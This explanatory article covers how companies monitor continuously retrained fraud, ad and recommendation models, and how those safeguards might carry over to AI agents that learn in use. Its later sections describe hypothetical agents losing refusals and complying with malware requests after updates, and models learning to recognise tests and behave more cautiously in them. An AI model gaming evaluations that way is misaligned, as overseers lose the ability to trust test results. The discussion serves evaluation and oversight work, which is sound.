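# Monitoring industrial models that are retrained continuously, and what carries over to AI agents that learn in use

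## Models retrained every day and agents that learn in use

Continuous retraining means replacing a machine-learning model with a newer version at short intervals, typically every day or every week. Payment companies do this with the models that score transactions for fraud, and advertising and social media companies do it with the models that choose what each person sees. These models soon get worse without updates, because people's interests, the available advertisements and criminals' methods all change quickly. The teams that run them have built tests, alarms and ways to undo a bad update. AI agents based on language models have now begun to change during use too, through new weights or notes they save for later tasks. Whether the older safeguards would work on such agents depends partly on how each system changes, and how often.

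### The retraining loop

A model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit past cases. A *snapshot*, often called a *checkpoint*, is a saved copy of the weights that engineers can test, serve to users or restore later.

*Unpacking How Ads Ranking Works @Pinterest*, an older conference talk by the engineer Mudgal, describes the retraining loop at Pinterest, an image-sharing site with about 460 million active users. When someone opens the app, the model receives facts about the person, the page and each candidate ad (*features*) and estimates the chance of a click. The system shows the winning ads and logs the features as they stood at that moment. A separate service logs what the person did next. Later, a job joins the two logs by a shared identifier, so each row pairs the features with the person's response.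 Training starts from the previous snapshot of the model and adjusts its weights to fit the new rows. Pinterest tests the new snapshot on the following day's data, gives it a version number and puts it into service. The ads shown using its estimates then generate the next batch of logs.

Recommendation systems follow much the same routine. In *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems*, Wang (2023) describes a job that begins at midnight, turns the past 24 hours of clicks and other responses into training examples, and trains on them once, starting from the previous day's snapshot. Engineers call this incremental training. It avoids retraining from scratch each night, but today's snapshot can inherit problems from yesterday's. Pinterest wanted incremental training because an ad may run for only a month or two. Neural networks made it possible, unlike the company's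 earlier models, which were built from decision trees.

### Fraud, ads and recommendations

Stripe, a payments company, scores payments for fraud with a system named Radar. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023, Radar uses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment to score it in under 100 milliseconds. About 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones, so it blocks about one legitimate payment for every attempted fraud. A model that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time but stop no fraud, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud model. Stripe's *AI for fraud detection* describes models that retrain both on confirmed fraud and on cases that earlier versions missed.

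In advertising, the prediction also helps set the price. Pinterest uses a second-price auction, in which the winner pays what the runner-up offered. In a simplified case, advertiser A bids $2 per click and the model predicts a 1% chance of a click, so A's offer for one showing of its ad is 2 cents. Advertiser B bids $1 with a predicted chance of 1.5%, so B's offer is 1.5 cents. A wins and pays 1.5 cents. If a faulty snapshot raises B's predicted chance to 3%, B's offer rises to 3 cents, and B wins and pays 2 cents for a showing that is worth only 1.5 cents to B.

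That example was a failure of *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 100,000 showings a 1% chance each, about 1,000 clicks follow. A model can rank ads correctly and still be miscalibrated. If a snapshot doubled every probability, the order would stay the same and the same ads would win, at twice the price. AUC, a common measure of model quality, would not change either, because it is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. In an extreme case Mudgal gives, predicting 1 where the usual figure is 0.01 means charging the advertiser a hundred times too much for that showing. Pinterest has many alerts for such spikes.

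A recommendation system usually predicts several responses at once, such as a click, a like or a share, and combines them into one score per item. In January 2026, the social network X published the code that does this for its main feed (PPC Land, 2026). X (2026) describes the ranker as a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code, reports a weight of 0.5 for the predicted chance of a like and 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. On those two terms alone, a post with a 10% chance of a like and 10 expected seconds of viewing scores 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. A post with a 2% chance of a like and 30 expected seconds scores 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.13, so it ranks higher, at least before five later adjustments.

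Likes and seconds are *proxy metrics*, measurable quantities that a company optimises in place of its real goal, such as satisfied users or a business that lasts. Mudgal warns that a system built only on clicks may promote spam, so Pinterest also predicts hides, saves and "good clicks". Wang puts retention, or whether people keep coming back, above clicks, but retention is also a proxy and can mislead. One version, LT7, averages the number of days in a week on which active users open the app. Suppose 100 people open it today, half of whom use it every day and half once a week. The average is 4. If 25 of the weekly users leave, the average rises to 5, although the app has lost a quarter of the day's audience. Wang advises trusting a rise in LT7 only when the total number of people who use the app on a given day has not fallen.

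Companies generally compare versions with an *A/B test*, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version, run both over the same days and compare the results. A holiday or news event affects both groups alike, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the new version. The test covers only the outcomes the company has chosen to measure.

### What can go wrong

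*Data drift* is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. If a payments company opens in a new country, its fraud model begins to receive payments with unfamiliar banks, currencies and hours of purchase. The signs of fraud may be the same, but the model has had few such payments to learn from.

Sometimes the inputs look much the same but their meaning changes, which researchers often call concept drift. Stripe reports that fraud on its network moved from mainly stolen cards towards a mix that includes rapid "card testing", in which criminals try many cards to find the ones that work. A burst of small payments that used to suggest a busy shop might now suggest an attack. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* similarly says that fixed rules tuned to last month's attack may miss this month's. In an old press release, preserved as Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*,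 Stripe also gave the speed of such changes as its reason for training new fraud models nightly.

*Failed training* happens when the data pipeline or the training run breaks and produces a bad snapshot, even if nothing in the outside world has changed. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, from October 2025, lists some common causes: missing values replaced by a placeholder number, a field whose type has changed, and a feature that one program calculates for training and another calculates differently for live use. One model's fault can also spread to another. Wang describes systems in which a small, fast model narrows the candidates before a larger one ranks them. Engineers train the small model towards the average of the real outcome and the large model's prediction. If a user clicked (an outcome of 1) and the large model had predicted 0.6, the target is 0.8. If a fault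 lowers that prediction to 0.1, the target drops to 0.55, and the small model learns from a wrong number even though nothing in its own code has failed.

*Objective drift* is harder to spot. The model's effective objective moves away from what its owners want, while its training metric still looks healthy. For example, a news feed might train each night on clicks. Lurid headlines get clicks, so each snapshot ranks them a little higher, and publishers write more of them. Over some months the feed becomes something its owners would not have chosen, even though the inputs are in order, the click predictions are well calibrated, and every training run succeeds.

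Engineers in industry seldom use that phrase. They talk about bad proxies or clickbait, and they tend to treat the problem as one of choosing better metrics. Most of their automatic alarms cover data drift, changed relations between inputs and outcomes, and failed training. Uber's monitoring system tracks missing values, shifts in features, the spread of the model's scores, calibration, and operational measures such as response time. Uber says its deployment safety work has so far concentrated mostly on the data side. Coverage can be thinner than that. Uber's *Model Excellence Scores* describes teams that commonly watch measures of predictive accuracy but neglect others, such as how fresh the training data is. A feed could drift towards clickbait and still pass all of these checks, though people reading retention figures or user complaints might catch it.

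### Learning agents

A recommender can account for a person's recent behaviour either by taking the last items they clicked as input, which changes no weights, or by training a block of weights that belongs to that user alone, which Wang calls a user ID embedding. Language-model agents offer a similar choice between changing the text the model reads and changing its weights.

An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or searching the web. A *continual learner* is an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, and *learning agent* here means one whose weights or memories change lastingly in this way. An agent either meets this definition or doesn't, but how well it learns is a matter of degree. That depends on how constantly it updates, how much useful knowledge it gains from each experience, and how much existing ability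 it loses in the process. This loss of ability is different from losing an update, which happens when an agent starts a new session without its earlier conversation and returns to its previous state. An agent loses ability when, for example, a weight update improves its Python but overwrites some of its French.

Five parts of an agent can change:

- **Weights.** Further training alters the model itself. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent Composer on users' responses, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe. Careless weight updates often degrade what a model could already do, which has held back wider use.
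- **Context.** This is the text in front of the model during a task, including the instructions and everything that has happened so far. It usually disappears when the session ends, so it counts as lasting learning only if the session is very long.
- **Memory store.** The agent saves text or other records and retrieves them in later tasks.
- **Scaffold.** Ordinary program code around the model decides when to call it and what to put in its context. Adding a step that makes the agent plan before it acts is a scaffold update.
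- **Tools.** An agent may write a small program for one job and keep it for the next. If the program has a bug, the bug stays too.

Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes written memory, in the form of notes, wikis and skill files (saved instructions for a type of task), as the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. Engram sells memory technology, so it has an interest in the matter. Its experiments also show that written memory and training can be combined. When it trained models to make better use of a fixed set of notes, accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across its benchmarks.

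Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offers a memory store for agents. According to its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the store is a set of files that the agent reads and edits, and a company can give each user a separate store or share one among many agents. One customer, Rakuten, reports 97% fewer first-pass errors. Deciding what to save is difficult because the agent has to choose before it knows what the next task will be, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out. Stores also fill up with duplicates and contradictions. *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature still in preview, describes a clean-up job in which Claude reads a store together with up to 100 past sessions and writes a reorganised copy, leaving the original unchanged.

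Memory lets an agent change between releases. In a release, a developer publishes new weights, and everyone who uses the new model gets the same ones. If two firms run Claude Opus 5.5 for a month with memory switched on, their agents will have the same weights but different notes, and may handle the same request differently, even though Anthropic has released nothing in that time. Composer's updates are more like releases, since Cursor trains and ships the snapshots centrally, but they come far too often for each to get a name and an announcement. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* contrasted such frequent updates with the practice of most other providers, which gave users a new model only every few months.

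### How often each system changes

| System | What changes | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many of Uber's thousands of models | Weights | Daily or weekly | Uber |
| Stripe Radar 2.0 (fraud) | Weights | Daily | Finextra |
| Pinterest ads | Weights, incrementally | Daily, possibly hourly | Mudgal |
| Recommenders in general | Weights, incrementally | At least daily | Wang |
| Cursor Tab (code suggestions) | Weights | 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a snapshot and collect data | Jackson and colleagues |
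| Cursor Composer (coding agent) | Weights | As often as every five hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| Claude agents with memory | Memory store | While the agent works | Anthropic |

The companies reported these figures themselves, except for Wang's, which draws on industry experience. The Stripe, Pinterest and general recommender rows describe practice from before 2025. Uber was still routinely retraining models daily or weekly in late 2025.

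Industrial teams could often update their models more than once a day, and some do. Wang calls updating at a much higher frequency "online learning". It lets a model adapt sooner to a user's latest interests, he writes, and base its predictions about a new item on real clicks soon after the first ones arrive. But a constant stream of data and deployments gives infrastructure failures more chances to do harm, and every version under comparison needs its own expensive cluster of machines. Comparing four experimental models with a baseline and a holdout model takes six clusters. Wang therefore recommends online learning only for systems that have become hard to improve in other ways. An agent's memory store needs no training cluster and changes whenever the agent saves a note, which may happen several times in one task.

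## Checking the data and each new version before release

A *release gate* is a test that a snapshot must pass before it serves anyone. A model that retrains every night has to be tested just as often, so programs do most of the checking. They inspect the new data, compare the new snapshot with the current one, and keep the current one in service if something looks wrong.

### Checking the data

Engineers check the data first because a fault caught there never reaches the model's weights. A *schema* check compares each field with its declared format and fails if, for example, a payment amount arrives as text. Other checks count missing values, confirm that the newest records are recent enough, and compare each feature's distribution with an earlier one. Uber requires its teams to record missing values as missing, because if they entered a zero instead, nobody could later tell an unrecorded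 toll from a free one.

An older incident at Uber shows the kind of damage such checks can prevent. According to Uber's *D3 An Automated System to Detect Data Drifts*, an experiment in the app began to log fares differently, and one component of the fare disappeared from 10% of sessions in key US cities. Uber trained important fare models on this data. A data scientist found the fault manually after 45 days.

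A common measure of such changes is the *population stability index*, or PSI. Engineers divide a feature's values into bins. For each bin they take e, the share of values they expect from an earlier period, and a, the actual share now. Then

PSI = the sum over all bins of (a − e) · ln(a/e).

Each bin adds a positive amount to the population stability index (PSI) if its share of the data has changed, and zero otherwise. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as a minor change and one above 0.25 as a major change.

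Suppose a fare component is normally missing from 1% of sessions, and a fault in some cities raises that to 11% there. With two bins, "missing" and "present", the first adds 0.10 × ln(0.11/0.01) = 0.240 to those cities' PSI and the second adds −0.10 × ln(0.89/0.99) = 0.011. The total is 0.25, which is high enough to page someone. But if those cities account for only a tenth of all sessions, the missing share across the company rises from 1% to 2%, and the company-wide PSI is 0.007, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

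That is a good reason to compute such measures separately for each region. Uber's monitoring system, Hue, can do this, and it can compare live data with the training data or with an earlier period in production. Uber reports that Hue finds anomalies within minutes and that, in high-risk cases, an alert can block a new model's release. Even when computed by region, PSI measures only changes in inputs, so it cannot detect concept drift, such as when bursts of small payments become a sign of card testing.

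Some models update every few minutes, which leaves less time to find a fault. *Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023) describes a small program that Outbrain, an advertising company, uses to watch the data for such models. The program tracks each feature's coverage (the share of examples in which it has a value), its cardinality (the number of different values), and how much it helps to predict the outcome. Engineers can set an alert for when one of these measures has moved by more than a fixed amount since an earlier time, or when its standard deviation exceeds half its average. Each copy needs less than a gigabyte of memory and two processor threads, so every team can run its own.

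In one case, a feature that several Outbrain teams had worked on went missing for a time, and both its coverage and its usefulness score dropped. When the values came back, the score recovered but varied by a different amount than before. Škrlj and colleagues took this as a sign that the process producing the feature had changed too. An engineer who looked only at missing values would probably have stopped investigating too early.

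An alarm about data drift is often caused by the company's own mistake. Huyen's Stanford course notes, *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), list causes such as a bug in the pipeline, the wrong model version, or a change to the app that changes how people behave. The head of technology at one monitoring company told Huyen that human error caused about 80% of the drifts its service caught. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests looking for a bug before retraining, which would otherwise train the model on the faulty data.

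### Scoring new data before training on it

A pipeline can test a model on new data before training on it. For each logged example, it gives the features to the current model, records the prediction, compares that with what the person did, and only then adjusts the weights. Engineers call this *progressive validation*, and McMahan and colleagues at Google described it in a 2013 paper on predicting ad clicks. The score takes almost no extra computation, because training has to compute a prediction anyway. Their model was a logistic regression, a simple formula that weights each feature and adds up the results, with more than a million features according to *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018).

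Google was still using the method in 2022 for a neural network with billions of weights. *On the Factory Floor*, by Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, explains that the model trains on more than 100 billion examples, once each and in chronological order. It therefore always predicts events later than the ones it has learned from, as it must in service. The team also doesn't need a separate test set, so every example can be used for training.

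Teams that train in daily batches can do something similar by testing each model on data from after its training period. *An Ensemble-based Approach to Click-Through Rate Prediction for Promoted Listings at Etsy* (2017) describes how Etsy, an online marketplace, trained candidate ad models on 31 days of data ending two days earlier, compared them on the previous day's data, and deployed the best one that day. If Etsy had split the same data at random, it could have trained a model on Tuesday evening's data and tested it on Tuesday morning's, and the score would have overstated how well the model would do with real customers.

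Progressive validation doesn't test the final snapshot, because it scores the weights just before each update. If the last batch of the night contains corrupt data, every recorded score may look normal while the saved weights are useless.

### Testing the snapshot

Teams close this gap by testing the saved snapshot itself on data held out of training. Meta does this with an internal system called Snapshot Validator, which its engineers described in July 2024. The validator scores each new snapshot of an ads model on held-out data to determine whether it may serve live traffic. Meta reports that the system reduced snapshot corruption by 74% in two years and covered more than 90% of its ads ranking models, without slowing their updates. Meta does not define corruption or give the initial number of corrupt snapshots, so the 74% shows a large improvement but not how often bad snapshots still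 get through.

A gate also needs a rule for which snapshots pass. *Trinity* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule used at MSN, Microsoft's news portal, while it was moving people to a new page layout. Each day the gate compares the new snapshot with the one in service on AUC, which measures ranking quality, and COPC, which measures calibration. COPC is the actual click rate divided by the predicted one, so it should be close to 1. To pass, the new snapshot must have a higher AUC, and its COPC can be further from 1 than the old one's by no more than a small tolerance. For example, if the old COPC is 0.95 and the tolerance is 0.02, a new snapshot with a COPC of 0.92 fails even if its AUC is higher, because its error of 0.08 exceeds the permitted 0.07.

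When the team switched the gate off and accepted every daily update, AUC in the new layout fell from 0.726 to 0.543, which is close to random guessing. COPC fell from 0.95 to 0.12, so people clicked about an eighth as often as the model predicted. In the old layout, which had far more data, AUC fell only from 0.869 to 0.852. A gate seems to matter most where data is scarce, because a single unusual day can change the model a lot.

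As printed, the rule favours the new snapshot, because the gate scores both snapshots on a day's data that only the new one was trained on. The results above come from later days and don't share this problem.

Small losses can also build up when a gate compares each snapshot only with the one before. If the gate allows accuracy to drop by up to 0.1% a night, accuracy could fall by about 3% in a month without any snapshot failing. Meta's engineers worry about slow declines like this because a small drop in quality looks much like an ordinary change in traffic. It would help to also compare each snapshot with one from a month ago, but the older snapshot will have gone stale, so beating it is weak evidence that the new one is good.

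### Calibration and spike alarms

COPC is an average, so it can hide expensive mistakes, such as the hundredfold overcharge that Mudgal warns of at Pinterest. Suppose each of 100,000 showings has a 1% chance of a click, and a snapshot predicts this correctly for all but ten, which it scores at 100%. It predicts about 1,010 clicks and about 1,000 occur, for a COPC of 0.99. Almost no calibration alarm would go off at that value, but advertisers would pay a hundred times too much for those ten showings.

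Pinterest therefore checks for spikes in the predictions, and a spike can stop a new model's validation. It also watches the median and the 99th percentile of the predictions as a new version goes into production. The ten bad showings are only 0.01% of the total, too few to noticeably change even the 99th percentile, so a team that wants to catch them needs an alarm on the highest prediction or on the number of predictions above a set limit. Pinterest also tests what a new model predicts when some features are missing, since features present in training sometimes fail to arrive in live service.

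Google's ads team needs calibration to hold for individual ads as well as on average, because an auction compares each ad with the others and with showing no ad. Anil and colleagues give the example of a search for yarn, where one shop's ad might have an estimated click rate of 15.3% and another's 10.4%. If the model overstates the second rate and understates the first by the same amount, the average is still right, but the wrong shop may win.

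### What breaks in practice

Most of these checks concern the model and its data, but many failures in practice come from ordinary software. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) studied outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most of the failures (60 of 96, according to Huyen) were not directly related to machine learning and had more to do with running a job across many computers. Typical faults were scheduling errors and jobs that joined data from several sources incorrectly. Another Google engineer, McGlohon (2021), gives a slightly different breakdown of the outages in *Demystifying ML in Production*, with 30% inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems.

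The study covers a single pipeline and counts outages without weighing the harm they did. It may also miss models that quietly make worse predictions, which are harder to notice than an outage that stops the service. Huyen warns that machine-learning faults can be more dangerous for that reason. Still, a release check that tests only predictions would miss many of the failures Google had. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, proposes a longer list of warning signs, including incomplete data, training that gets stuck, and a model that will not load or responds much more slowly than before. For a model that retrains regularly, Underwood suggests predicting its reliability from its recent runs.

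Training itself can also fail, as *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) describes for the models that rank videos on YouTube. Training normally reduces the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Sometimes the loss jumps and then recovers, usually without lasting harm to the model. In a full divergence, the loss rises sharply within a few training steps and stays high. AUC falls to 0.5, so the model ranks no better than chance.

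The cause is a training step that is too large for the shape of the loss. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and a loss of 10w². The loss is lowest at w = 0, and its slope is 20w. Each training step subtracts the slope multiplied by a chosen learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.04, a step changes w to w − 0.8w = 0.2w, and the weight quickly approaches zero. With a rate of 0.11, a step changes w to w − 2.2w = −1.2w. The weight overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started, so the next step is even larger. In this example, the weight approaches zero only if the learning rate is below 0.1, and that limit is lower for a steeper curve.

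Models that retrain continuously are especially prone to this. Their data keeps changing, which can suddenly make the curve steeper, and they need a high learning rate to keep up with it. YouTube's rankers also predict several outcomes with shared layers of weights, so one bad prediction task can disturb the rest. Checking quality before release keeps a broken model away from users, but it cannot stop the divergence or recover the wasted computing time. Tang and colleagues therefore developed a method that shrinks dangerous updates much more aggressively than the usual methods.

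Divergence was still a problem at Google in October 2026. In *Understanding and Mitigating Training Instability in Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a short-video recommender in which the gradients explode first, then the weights, then the loss. They combined several fixes, including limits on the size of updates and a loss function that reacts less to extreme errors. Measured gradients fell by 83.6% and the loss by 64.8%, though part of that fall may come from the new loss function, which gives smaller values for the same large errors. More convincingly, in a stress test with a learning rate five times higher, the original model consistently diverged while the new one finished training.

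A broken snapshot does more harm under incremental training, because the next training run starts from it. A gate should therefore control both whether a snapshot may serve users and whether later training may build on it. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) describes a version of this that works within a single training run. A controller checks proposed updates using signals such as a small validation test. If an update looks harmful, the controller rejects it and returns to the last accepted snapshot.

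### Better scores that bring no benefit

A snapshot can genuinely pass all these tests and still fail to help. In February 2026, Cheng, Wang and colleagues described such a case at Pinterest, where they were replacing a model that predicts which ads will lead to a purchase or another *conversion* and passes the best ones to a slower, more precise model. Offline, the new versions cut a measure of prediction error by 20–45%, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Online-offline discrepancy*. In live tests, the cost of each conversion stayed the same or rose slightly for an important group of ads.

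The team first ruled out a bug in the offline tests as the cause of the gap. Raising the new model's share of traffic from about 20% to 70% didn't help, and its servers were no slower than the old model's. The engineers then found that several groups of features had never reached the live system. These features described the ads and included counts of recent conversion visits on other websites, according to sysdesign-wiki. They were in the training logs, so the model learned to rely on them, and they were also in the held-out data, so using them improved its offline test results.

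A second cause was a mismatch between model versions. One half of the model turns the user's request into a list of numbers, the other half does the same for each ad, and the model then compares the two lists. Pinterest computes the ads' lists in advance, so in live service a request processed by today's snapshot of the model could be compared with ads processed by yesterday's. The offline test used a single snapshot for both.

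Fixing these faults closed most of the gap between the system the engineers had tested and the one that was running. More held-out data would not have exposed Pinterest's missing features, because the logs contained all of them. A better model still did not always lower advertisers' costs, because later stages of the system sometimes limited the gain. Cheng and colleagues conclude that offline measures are "necessary, not sufficient". Gaps between offline and online performance are common enough that DoorDash, a delivery company, published a guide to investigating them, *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024).

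### A gate for learning agents

The same kind of gate can work for an agent whose weights change, as long as the developer saves a snapshot before each release. Every snapshot has to pass a suite of test tasks, which takes the place of the held-out data. Cursor already tests new snapshots of its coding agent before releasing them. Uber said in October 2025 that it was extending its safety work to agents, with measures such as how often they comply with policy and make things up.

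Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose testing every update on two sets of requests. One set stays the same, to show what has changed, and the other is fresh, to show how the agent copes with new conditions. On the fixed set they compute the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions:

D = the probability that g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x).

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, asking a person for help or authorising an action. Suppose a team runs 1,000 fixed requests through both versions and gets these results:

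| | New version declines | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version declines | 85 | 15 |
| Old version answers | 15 | 885 |

Both versions decline 100 requests, so a report on the refusal rate would show no change. But 30 requests have a different outcome, so D is 3%. Someone can read those 30 to check whether the 15 new answers include anything dangerous.

The statistic D is useful mainly for finding requests to read. Abbas and colleagues point out that a change may be an improvement. D also misses an answer that has gone from right to wrong, because both versions still answered. Agents vary from run to run too, and if two runs of the old version differ on 2% of requests, a D of 3% means much less. And if only 20 of the 1,000 requests are dangerous, an agent could start complying with all 20 and D would rise by only two percentage points. A sensible gate would report the dangerous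 requests separately and set a much stricter limit for them. Abbas and colleagues offer a framework without an experiment, so their work doesn't show which limits would suit a real agent.

Many test suites for agents measure only capability, such as the share of coding tasks solved, so a model that has lost its refusals can still pass them. For example, an agent might solve 400 of 500 coding tasks and refuse 98 of 100 requests to write malware. After an update, it might solve 410 of the coding tasks but refuse only 40 of the malware requests. If the release check consists only of the 500 coding tasks, the new version passes with a better score. Losing refusals may even raise the score, if the old version sometimes refused harmless tasks because they looked suspicious. Researchers have seen refusals weaken in agents that train on their own output.

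In a close parallel from recommendation research, training improved what the usual tests measure but damaged something else. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports experiments on recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The first few recommendations improved, but on one dataset the chance that the right item appeared anywhere in the top 500 fell by 5.1 percentage points, which a test of the top ten could not reveal. Adding a training term that preserved the old order of items outside the rewarded lists recovered 4.4 of those points and kept the gain at the top. Similarly, an agent's developers could keep testing refusals, and perhaps train on them, even when an update is meant only to improve the code it writes.

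### When safety evaluations expire

Safety evaluators usually assume that the public will get the model they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that continual learning invalidates this assumption. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant refuses to write malware during testing. After release, the assistant updates its weights based on what satisfies users. Some users object to a refusal and explain, many of them truthfully, that they are security professionals. Over thousands of conversations, the model learns that giving in usually pleases people. After six months, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model accurately, even though nobody has attacked it.

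An evaluation can expire as a model learns, because refusals and coding skills share the same weights. No part of the network is reserved for safety, so an update that improves one can overwrite the other. How quickly the evaluation expires would depend on how much the model learns, and from what. This argument applies most strongly to a model that changes continuously while people use it. Cursor's agent changes as often as every five hours, but in separate snapshots, so Cursor can test exactly what it releases. An automatic test suite may be able to keep up with almost five snapshots a day, but biologists or security experts who need weeks to probe a model cannot.

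One of the Oxford proposals is a *drift limit*. A developer would measure how far the current model has moved from the one evaluators examined, and a new evaluation would start automatically if the distance passed a set limit. An evaluation could also have a *validity horizon*, which states how long its results should hold. The developer could use the outcome-change statistic to measure drift, provided they compare each version with the one evaluators examined. Suppose each update changes the outcome of a different 1% of the fixed requests. A 2% limit on the change between consecutive versions would never trigger a new evaluation, but after ten updates the agent would treat 10% of the requests differently from the version in the report.

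Distance is harder to define than this example suggests. Developers could measure the change in the weights, but a large change may hardly affect behaviour, and a small one may lead the model to answer a request it used to refuse. The results of behavioural tests depend on which requests are included. The model might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them, especially if test conversations end up in its training data. The Oxford article suggests that developers check the internal mechanisms behind refusals after every update, though it acknowledges that the tools for this do not exist yet and that none of its proposals is fully developed.

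The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative leaves memory out of its argument, reasoning that a developer can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Abbas and colleagues also see memory as the safer place for new information. They would keep recent facts there, watch how the agent uses them, move only those that prove stable into the weights, and run regression tests at that point. But saved notes can change an agent's behavior just as new weights can, so a developer who tests an agent with an empty memory store learns little about how it will behave with a month of notes. The developer could test the agent with a copy of its store, but the result would begin to go out of date as soon as the agent saved its next note.

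## Running a new version in shadow

A snapshot can pass every test on stored data and still fail in service, as Pinterest's ad model did when some of its features never reached the live system. Engineers can look for such faults with a *shadow deployment*, in which the new snapshot receives live requests and the system records its outputs, but the current version still makes every decision.

### How it works

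When a payment arrives, the serving system copies the request and sends it to both models. Suppose the current model gives the payment a fraud score of 40 out of 100 and the candidate gives it 97. The system acts only on the current model's score, so the payment goes through. It logs both scores under the same identifier, and a later job compares the models over thousands or millions of payments. Engineers look at how often the two disagree, how the spread of scores has changed, and whether the candidate crashed or responded too slowly. SE-ML's *Enable Shadow Deployment*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends the method for every machine-learning application in production.

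Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes automated shadow runs that lasted days or weeks, sometimes with several candidates tested against one current model. A candidate usually needs most of the same features as the current model, so the service fetched only the extra ones. Under heavy load, it could pause the candidates to protect the live models. Pausing them is sensible, but the comparison may then lack data from the busiest hours, when a slow model would do the most damage.

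By October 2025, Uber offered two modes of shadow testing. With *endpoint shadowing*, a team chooses how much traffic to copy and writes its own checks, which suits models with complicated business rules but takes more work to set up. *Deployment shadowing* runs automatically wherever Uber supports it, and then mainly detected shifts in the predictions. Uber said shadow testing was part of over 75% of its critical online use cases, and it planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025. It does not appear to have published a newer figure.

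Uber also gives each family of models a safety score, which combines four measures:

- the share of production models that the team has evaluated offline in the last 30 days
- the share of production deployments that it has validated with live shadow traffic
- how much of the code its unit tests cover
- the share of production models with active performance monitoring and alerts

By mid-2025, over 75% of Uber's critical models had scored at least Intermediate on its scale. The score measures whether safeguards are in place, so a team could score well with a shadow test whose results nobody reads. Uber also gives full credit to teams that run their own live experiments instead, so some models that count as covered may never have run in shadow.

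### Champions and challengers

Banks call the model that decides real cases the *champion* and a candidate the *challenger*. The challenger scores the same payments or loan applications, and replaces the champion if it does better over an agreed period. Some banks also call a model a challenger when it decides a small share of real cases, which is a canary release.

The challenger may rank payments as well as the champion and still block many more of them, because fraud teams usually block every payment above a fixed score. Suppose the threshold is 95 and the champion blocks 0.5% of payments, or 5,000 in a million. The challenger puts the payments in the same order but gives the risky ones slightly higher scores, so 0.8% of all payments exceed 95. It would block 8,000 in a million, or 60% more, although its AUC is the same.

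Sift, a fraud-detection company, built a check for this problem, which Dadok (2018), in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, describes. Sift's customers choose their own thresholds, so the check computes the relative change in the share of events above every whole-number score from 0 to 100:

θ = (p_new − p_old) / p_old.

Here p_old and p_new are the shares above the threshold under the old and new models. Sift uses the relative change because it better reflects the effect on a fraud team's workload. If a review queue grows from 20% of traffic to 21%, the reviewers have 5% more work, but if it grows from 0.5% to 1.5%, they have three times as much. The check raises an alarm only when the whole confidence interval for θ lies outside an acceptable range. Sift can then rescale the new scores, or warn the customer and suggest a new threshold. Rescaling is risky because a real increase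 in fraud may have raised the share of payments scoring above 95.

Sift ran the two models on different samples of traffic. A shadow deployment gives both models the same payments, which makes small changes much easier to detect. If the old model blocks 500 payments in one sample of 100,000 and the new model blocks 550 in another, the difference could easily be luck. Now suppose both models score the same 100,000 payments, and the new model blocks 60 that the old one allowed and allows 10 that the old one blocked. If the models were equally strict, those 70 disagreements would split roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split of 60 to 10.

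Shadowing can also provide some evidence about which model is right. In the earlier example, the champion allowed the 3,000 extra payments that the challenger would have blocked, so the bank can wait and see which ones customers report as fraud. If 300 are fraudulent, the challenger would have stopped those but also blocked 2,700 legitimate ones. The bank can't do the same for payments that the champion blocked, because they never went through.

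The gap is wider for recommendations. When the candidate would have put a different video at the top of the page, the log contains no response to that page because nobody saw it. Shadowing can show that two rankers differ on 30% of top positions, but a company needs a live test to learn which ranking people prefer.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that was the best-known US guidance for banks on testing models. The new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) puts more weight on matching the checks to the risk, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. American Banker reports that the regulators left generative and agentic AI out of its scope because these are new and changing quickly. So if a bank replaces a conventional fraud model with an agent, the guidance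 doesn't cover the new system.

### Why agents are harder to shadow

A fraud model running in shadow produces a number, which the system can ignore. A shadow agent with working tools could actually send an email, delete a file or pay an invoice, so its developer has to block the tools or simulate them.

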